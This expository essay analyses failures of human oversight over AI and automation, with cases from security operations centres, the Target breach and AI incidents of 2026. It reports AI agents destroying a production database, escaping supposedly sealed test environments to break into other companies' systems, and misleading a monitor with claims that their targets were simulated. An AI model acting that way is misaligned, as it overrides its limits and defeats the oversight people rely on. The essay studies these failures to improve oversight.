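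Gaube and colleagues judged the effectiveness of oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The least demanding form of effective oversight requires a person to take over when the system fails. A more demanding form requires the person to detect errors, and the most demanding requires the person and the system together to do better than either would alone.

Researchers tried a planning template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave the job to the other, much as Norman's two pilots did with the fire extinguisher. This suggests the template can expose gaps in a plan, but the researchers did not measure whether using it reduced harm.

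### When nobody could have stepped in

A coding agent deleted the production database and backups of the company PocketOS in about nine seconds, according to Wang, Zhu and colleagues. If an employee had been watching but unable to react in time, an analyst using Rasmussen's definition could have recorded a human malfunction, because the task required someone to stop the deletion and the employee did not.

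If no employee could have acted in time, variation in this employee's performance made no difference. The task was unsuited to people in general, so the malfunction is attributable to whoever assigned the task or designed the system.

An analyst using the 1981 question chart for causes could still attribute the error to the employee, because an agent that always works this fast is a permanent condition, like a bad control panel, rather than a change.

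Bainbridge argued that failures lasting only a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. At PocketOS, the agent had used an access token that the company had for managing domain names, but the token also allowed it to delete the database. A token with narrower rights would have blocked the deletion without anyone having to react quickly.

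A shortage of time is harder to see when it builds up over a working day. Suppose an insurer has one person approve 200 AI decisions in eight hours, and a proper check takes four minutes. The reviewer can properly check only 120. If ten of the 200 decisions are wrong, on average four of them will be among the 80 left unchecked, and missing those four is a failure of planning. If the reviewer also misses two of the six wrong decisions they did check, those two misses may be the reviewer's own malfunctions.

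A reviewer who spots a wrong decision but lacks the authority to change it has done the monitoring correctly. Gaube and colleagues warned that such arrangements create an illusion of control and can make individual overseers scapegoats for designers or organisations.

Woods and colleagues suggest a useful test, which is to ask what competent peers would have done. Skitka's students who used the automated aid had accurate instruments and permission to act, and students without the aid rarely missed the same events. The aided students' omissions were therefore malfunctions, although the aid helped to cause them. The test is less useful for long periods of monitoring, because competent peers would lose concentration too.

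The incidents that Wang, Zhu and colleagues collected include a fatal Tesla crash. The driver had used Autopilot regularly for months. On the last trip it was on for 37 minutes, during which he had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in total, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. He had been warned and could have taken the wheel, so there are grounds to record a human malfunction. An investigator should also record that the design let the car keep driving itself while he ignored the warnings.

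## Human oversight failures in AI-assisted cybersecurity

Cybersecurity teams also supervise automated systems, but they face opponents who may be trying to deceive them. Many large organisations assign this work to a security operations centre, a team that monitors computers and networks for attacks and responds to them.

### How a security operations centre works

Detection software checks network activity against a set of rules and raises an alert when something matches, such as an account that logs in from two distant countries within an hour. A first-level analyst investigates the alert and either closes it as harmless or escalates it to more experienced colleagues. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) points out that a closed alert may receive no further review. An analyst who wrongly closes an alert may therefore let an attack continue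 unseen, whereas a needless escalation wastes colleagues' time.

Most alerts are harmless, because a detection rule has matched something normal for the organisation. For example, large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft but may be scheduled backups. Analysts need local knowledge to tell the difference.

For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers worked as first-level security analysts at a large university during about 14 months of fieldwork. For a typical alert, an analyst checked the reputation of an outside address, searched the logs for the computer that had contacted it, identified the device and found its owner. Each search depended on the result of the one before. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs, and only a small fraction of it judging whether an intrusion was real.

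In terms of Rasmussen's decision ladder, most of this time is spent on observation and little on identification. An AI tool that collects evidence takes over observation, and one that also delivers a verdict takes over identification as well.

### What AI does there in 2026

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) reviews 87 core studies of AI that screens alerts. It groups the AI's uses into filtering alerts, ranking them, linking related ones and supporting analysts with generative AI.

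Organisations differ in how they use language models for security work. Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). Most valued language models for routine writing, such as incident reports and summaries of new threats, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. However, the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees was already using one to automate parts of incident response, including sorting alerts about logins from distant places.

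Microsoft sells an agent that judges emails employees have reported as suspicious. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) says that the agent closes the emails it judges harmless, so analysts see only the rest.

| What the AI does | Example | What the analyst still does |
|---|---|---|
| Collects evidence and drafts a report | The university's AI companion, which can search systems but not change them | Checks the evidence and decides |
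| Proposes a verdict | Microsoft's agent, as Bono tested it | Agrees or disagrees |
| Closes alerts or takes other action | Microsoft's agent in normal use | Handles what the agent passes on |

### More alerts than hours

Tsegai and colleagues cite earlier research in which analysts processed tens of thousands of alerts a day. A much smaller number can already exceed a team's capacity. Suppose that a centre receives 3,000 alerts a day and a proper investigation takes five minutes:

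3,000 × 5 minutes = 15,000 minutes = 250 hours.

At five minutes per alert, ten analysts working eight hours each can investigate 960 of the 3,000 alerts, or 32 per cent. Looking at every alert would leave only 96 seconds for each. If an attack is among the 2,040 alerts that nobody has time to investigate, the malfunction lies in the planning, as it did for the insurer's overloaded reviewer.

AI can close this gap, but the analysts then cannot check all of its work. Suppose it closes 2,500 alerts and escalates 500. Investigating the 500 takes about 42 hours. In the remaining 38 hours, the team can check about 460 of the closed alerts, or 18 per cent. If the AI has wrongly closed ten real attacks, a random check of that size will include about two of them on average, with a 13 per cent chance of including none. Daily checks would soon give a manager a good estimate of how often the AI misses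 attacks, but most of the missed attacks would still go ahead.

### How far analysts rely on a verdict

The best evidence about reliance comes from Bono's randomised trial. Bono works for Microsoft, so the company was testing its own product. In the trial, 167 security analysts each judged 25 real emails. A control group of 52 received the emails in random order without AI help. Another 56 saw the AI agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the emails it classified as malicious listed first.

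The agent had classified these emails correctly, so Bono made up some errors. Each analyst's set included one malicious email that the agent had supposedly classified as harmless and one harmless email that it had supposedly classified as malicious.

| Agent's verdict | What the analyst did | With the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly "malicious" | Called the email malicious | 88% | 82% |
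| Correctly "harmless" | Called the email harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Wrongly "malicious" | Called the email malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Wrongly "harmless" | Called the email harmless | 46% | 17% |

The differences for "harmless" verdicts were too large to be chance, but those for "malicious" verdicts were not. Analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict missed the malicious email 46 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent in the control group.

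Most of these misses were human malfunctions by the standard of what competent peers would have done, because 83 per cent of the control group caught the same kind of email. The verdict still helped to cause them. If 17 of every 46 misses would have happened anyway, the other 29 came from the verdict or from the order of the emails. The order could matter because analysts who have just worked through a run of suspicious emails may expect the rest to be harmless.

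The verdicts also reduced false alarms. For the 20 emails that the agent called harmless, analysts who saw the verdict raised about 2.7 false alarms on average, compared with about 6.7 in the control group. They also missed 0.29 more malicious emails on average, or one for about every 14 false alarms avoided. The verdicts therefore did more harm than good on these emails if a missed malicious email is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm, which might be true in an organisation that a single stolen password could expose.

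Bono used the results to defend closing "harmless" emails without review, arguing that analysts would mostly agree with the agent anyway. But analysts who saw the wrong verdict still caught 54 per cent of the malicious emails, and they would catch none of those that the agent closed without review. The main argument for skipping review is that it saves time. Bono estimated that analysts would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if the agent made no errors, and about three times as many under less favourable assumptions. Most of the gain came from having fewer emails to read.

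The analysts were using the agent for the first time and judged only 25 emails, so the trial could not show what happens after months of mostly correct verdicts. Thurner and colleagues interviewed a manager who expected people to skip a review once, find that nothing went wrong, and skip it again. "Habits shift, and in the end, the LLM makes more and more decisions," the manager said. Rasmussen described a similar process, in which work drifts towards a safety boundary without anyone noticing.

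### What the other studies measured

Banstola and colleagues built an AI companion for the university's analysts, who used it voluntarily during the last four months of the fieldwork. In more than 90 per cent of cases, the analysts reused its output in the report that closed the alert. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50 per cent of their time, based on analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand. Reuse is not a measure of accuracy, because analysts could paste the output into a report without checking it.

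The researchers also let analysts rewrite the companion's instructions to match their own way of working, and found that analysts who made more changes became more comfortable trusting its output. This helps adoption but may weaken oversight. An analyst who never checks a certain log could write instructions that leave it out, and the companion would then not check it either.

Tsegai and colleagues measured how accurately AI agents investigate security alerts without human analysts. They replayed records of a four-day attack on a company network and had the agents investigate 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack. With each of five common ways of organising their work, the agents missed between 40 and 70 per cent of the attack alerts. With four of the five, they closed at least 88 per cent of the attack alerts for which their searches found no records, although an empty search may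 mean only that the agent looked in the wrong place. When agents reviewed their own decisions, they corrected 16 wrong ones but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

The researchers then divided the work among three agents. The first had to commit to a verdict, the second challenged it using the same shared record of the evidence but reasoning separately, and the third decided between them, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. This arrangement missed only 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts. However, two detection rules accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a program that escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed only 2.2 per cent. Nobody would have known that in advance, but the result is little evidence of how the arrangement would handle attacks that leave more varied traces.

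The remaining evidence comes from an interview study and a survey, neither of which measured how often analysts make errors. Thurner and colleagues' interviewees rated over-reliance as the greatest of five risks, ahead of invented information and leaked data, and a few admitted that they did not always check AI output. The causes they named included inexperience, time pressure, fatigue, growing trust and convincing explanations. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 analysts for *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* and found that they preferred tasks to be either entirely human or fully automated rather than shared.

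### Earlier error taxonomies in information security

Security researchers borrowed from the industrial taxonomies well before language models. In *Human errors and violations in computer and information security*, Kraemer and Carayon (2007) interviewed 16 network administrators and security specialists and used such taxonomies to help classify the errors the participants described. The network administrators tended to see ordinary users' errors as intentional and their own as unintentional. Whether an act is classed as an error or a violation may therefore depend on who describes it, so counts of violations based on reports by security staff may be biased.

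In *How significant is human error as a cause of privacy breaches?*, Liginlal, Sim and Khansa (2009) applied Reason's Generic Error-Modelling System to publicly reported privacy breaches in the United States and found that mistakes in processing information made up the largest group of cases involving human error. But public reports seldom describe what the person intended, so it is hard to tell slips from mistakes.

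Both studies dealt mainly with people whose acts create a weakness or a breach. By contrast, a security analyst who closes the wrong alert fails to stop a breach that someone else caused. Research on that problem has drawn more on automation bias. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* reviews 48 articles on automation bias and related topics.

### One wrong verdict, three mechanisms

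Suppose that at 2 a.m. thieves steal data from a company's file server in a large encrypted transfer. An AI tool classifies the transfer as a routine backup and recommends closing the alert, and the analyst approves.

| Facet | Likely entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Operation: supervisory control |
| External mode | Omission of a task, namely escalating the alert |
| Internal malfunction | Identification |
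| Mechanism | Depends on how the analyst came to approve |
| Cause | Wrong information about the state of the system |
| Shaping factors | Possibly time pressure or a badly designed display |
| Situation factors | Familiar task on demand, night shift |

The wrong verdict counts as a cause if the tool normally classifies such transfers correctly. If the tool labels every night-time transfer a backup, its bias is a permanent condition, and the analyst should also record it as a shaping factor. The same distinction arose with the valve light at Three Mile Island.

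Everything in the table except the mechanism could be the same for three analysts who went wrong in different ways.

The analyst has approved 200 verdicts that night and approves this one out of habit, although the screen contradicts it by showing that the server has no scheduled backups. This is stereotype fixation. A more detailed explanation from the AI would not help, because the analyst is not reading the explanations. The centre could shorten the queue, or require the analyst to enter a reason for closing an alert whenever the records contradict the verdict.

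The analyst notices the message about backups and stops to consider what the transfer is. It is large, encrypted and in the middle of the night, like hundreds of backups the analyst has seen, so the analyst takes it for another one. This error is a familiar association short cut. Shortening the queue would do little to prevent it, because the analyst has already stopped to look. It would be better to display the data's destination next to its size and time, since the destination distinguishes a backup from a theft. Analysts could also practise on pairs of cases that differ only in destination.

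**An unchecked assumption.** The analyst does ask where the data went. The AI's report lists no suspicious destination, and the analyst assumes, without checking, that the tool searched the right log. That log had not arrived, so the search came back empty. The tool should list which logs it searched and whether they held any records for that period, and it should not recommend closing an alert based on an empty search. Tsegai and colleagues' results suggest that this scenario is realistic, because their agents often treated an empty search as a sign of safety.

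A security centre has better evidence for telling these mechanisms apart than most industrial plants did. Its software can record that the analyst approved after two seconds, or opened the destination record and read it for a minute. Such records would distinguish the unchecked assumption from the habit fairly well. The short cut is harder to recognise, because a quick approval could come from an analyst who did not look or from one who recognised a backup at a glance. Identifying it would require asking the analyst soon afterwards. Bono's trial recorded analysts' decisions but not their reasoning, so it does not show which mechanism produced the 46 per cent.

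### The Target breach of 2013

In late 2013, thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target, along with personal information on up to 70 million customers. The case predates today's AI, and the automated system involved was conventional malware-detection software. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff report, *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), reconstructed the events from press articles and expert analyses before Target had finished its own investigation.

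According to the report, the attackers entered Target's network with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. On 30 November they installed programs to move the stolen card data out of the network, and they updated these around 2 December. The detection software raised urgent alerts each time, and a second security product had flagged the same server around the end of November. Target's security staff did not respond to the alerts and had not allowed the software to delete malicious programs automatically. The attackers began moving the data out on 2 December, and Target's officials testified that they learned of the breach from the Department of Justice on 12 December.

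| Facet | Entry for the unanswered alerts | Support in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Operation: supervisory control | Good |
| External mode | Omission of a task | Good |
| Internal malfunction | Detection or identification | Not enough to choose |
| Mechanism | Not stated | None |
| Cause | Not stated | None |
| Shaping factors | An uninformative alert name; possibly frequent false alarms | The name is reported; the false alarms are a conjecture |
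| Situation factors | Familiar task on demand | Plausible |

If nobody read the alerts, the failed step was detection, and Target needed more staff or a better way of routing urgent alerts. If somebody read them and took them for false alarms, the failed step was identification, and the alerts needed to be more informative. The software had labelled the threat only as "malware.binary". The committee's staff thought security staff might have dismissed such an alert if the system raised alarms often, but had no evidence of how often it did.

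The decision against automatic deletion needs its own record, though it may not have been an error. Software that deletes a legitimate program by mistake could stop a shop from taking payments, so a retailer has a reason to leave the decision to people. The choice became dangerous only because nobody responded to the alerts, and a slow response would have mattered less if the software had deleted the malicious programs itself. A record of only the unanswered alerts would leave out this interaction.

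The report also faults Target for not isolating its most sensitive systems from the part of the network that suppliers could reach. This would be a latent condition in Reason's terms. Target had passed an outside assessment of its card security that September, so passing such an assessment does not guarantee that a company's systems are secure.

### What supervisors saw and did in the 2026 incidents

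In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had reached the internet from test environments that were meant to be sealed, then gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Both companies were testing the models' hacking ability without the usual safeguards and relied on the isolation of the test environments to prevent harm.

OpenAI's technical report and a shorter account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describe what its staff noticed.

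| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not grasp the significance of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | They traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | A shared service had failed, and there were signs that someone had taken control of it | They took the service offline, withdrew access and fixed the weakness they had found |
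| 7 July | | They resumed the tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed an intrusion | They contacted the company as a customer |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led to evidence of the agents' activity | They stopped the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the June alert. Detection clearly succeeded in the first response, because staff investigated the alert and found its source. The response did not fit the actual danger, so the Risø chart would stop at identification. One possible mechanism is a familiar association short cut. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack, so tracing an alert to a test seems to explain it. This is a guess, because the published timeline includes the decision but not the reasoning behind it.

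Hindsight can also make it easy to judge the June decision too harshly. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Whether the on-call staff erred depends on what they could see, and an important observation from May apparently did not reach the people who needed it. The scheme would require a separate record for that, under administration or management.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic told its models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open. Neither organisation knew, and Anthropic's staff received no alert. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped. It began reviewing 141,006 past test runs on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and halted all its cybersecurity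 tests the same day.

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar criticised Anthropic because that incident had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed in its first search and found in August.

Here the human malfunction occurred in preparing the test, much as a technician's error after a safety test occurs in restoring the equipment. If each organisation assumed that the connection was closed, the mechanism was assumption in place of observation, and the remedy is to test the connection before every run. A case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needs a different classification. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access before the model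 took unauthorised actions online. Checking the connection would only have confirmed that it was open as planned. If there was an error, it lay in the choice of plan or in the limits attached to the permission.

### Where the industrial scheme strains

Attackers can deliberately imitate the cues that analysts use to recognize harmless activity. The attackers at Target disguised their software as a legitimate management product and sent the data out between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to hide it among ordinary business traffic. A plant operator may also mistake a leak for ordinary use when a tank level is low, but that resemblance is not deliberate. Suppose that analysts have learned to trust transfers by the backup program because 9,999 in 10,000 were harmless. Once thieves discover this, they may disguise all their transfers as backups, and the analysts' good record will no longer predict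 how often they will miss a theft. Last year's error rate is therefore less useful in security than in a plant.

The presence of an opponent also weakens the method Leplat and Rasmussen used for the lorry accident, which was to look for a change that would break the sequence of events. The committee's staff reasoned similarly that a defender needs to break only one link in the chain of steps an attacker must complete. Unlike the steep slope in the lorry accident, however, an attacker can look for another route when one is blocked. Some of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees also worried that attackers would plant text to mislead the AI. The analyst would then receive a wrong verdict that the attacker had helped to cause, but under the 1981 list of causes this would count only as wrong information.

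The volume of machine activity was a greater obstacle to human oversight in these cases than its speed. OpenAI's staff had two weeks between the June alert and the intrusion at Hugging Face, and Target's had about two days between the first urgent alert and the first theft of data. When Anthropic widened its search, it scanned about 481 million records of model activity, and a first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review. Reading those at one minute each would take people about 153,000 hours, or 77 working years, so the company used a model to read them. Its supervisors then depended on this second AI system to find the errors of the first.

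*Persuasive explanations* have no close equivalent on a control panel, because a gauge can give a wrong reading but not an argument for it. Anthropic tested a new monitor on the records of its most serious incident and found that the monitor would have missed it, because it accepted the agent's reasoning that the systems under attack were simulated. The company also admitted that its first report had relied too much on the model's statements about its beliefs. A human analyst who reads a sound argument based on selected evidence may reason carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion. One investigator could classify this error as an assumption in place of observation, and another as a failure to consider some condition. Analysts in Bono's trial saw the verdict and the explanation together, so the results cannot separate the effects of the two.

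*Errors in granting permissions* happen long before an alert. One of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees, who tests companies' defences, had found an AI assistant whose setup exposed all employees' salaries. The 1981 scheme can record such an error because its tasks include administration, but an incident record that begins with the alert may omit it. Withdrawing a temporary permission is also an isolated act that people can easily forget, like reopening a valve after a test.

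Rasmussen's 1982 classification fits best where an analyst judges a single alert using the evidence on the screen. It separates the wrong verdict from how the analyst came to accept it. Software logs can also record how many opportunities for error there were and how many slips were corrected, counts that industrial plants lacked.

### Which remedies anyone has tested

| Proposal | Basis |
|---|---|
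| Let AI sort reported emails so that analysts see likely attacks first | Bono's randomised trial of one product |
| Have a separate AI agent challenge a verdict before an alert is closed | Tsegai and colleagues' test on replayed alerts, without human analysts |
| Present evidence in the form that analysts would have collected themselves | Banstola and colleagues' field observations, which measured use but not accuracy |
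| Set the AI to escalate when in doubt | The opinion of a majority of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees |
| Slip known attacks into the queue to keep analysts alert | Analogy with simulator practice |
| Have a second person check permissions after each job | Analogy with checks on valves after maintenance |
| Choose the remedy by the analyst's mechanism of error | Analogy with Rasmussen's scheme |

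The literature review *Humans and Automation* recommends more automation for well-defined, less severe threats and human control for ambiguous ones. This matches Rasmussen's view that routine and unforeseen situations require different kinds of thinking. In security, however, attackers have an incentive to make severe threats look minor and well-defined, so someone still has to check a sample of the alerts that the AI handles alone.

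Setting an AI to escalate more often also takes up more of analysts' time. In the centre with 3,000 alerts, an AI that escalated 1,000 of them instead of 500 would create about 83 hours of investigation for a team with 80 hours available. The analysts would have no time left to check the closed alerts and would have to hurry through the escalated ones.

Researchers could test the last proposal in the table by giving analysts three kinds of wrong verdict, each designed to trigger one mechanism, and randomly assigning the remedies. If a list of the searched logs reduced errors from unchecked assumptions but not errors from habit, that would support using Rasmussen's mechanisms in security work. If every remedy reduced every kind of error equally, a centre could skip classifying the errors.
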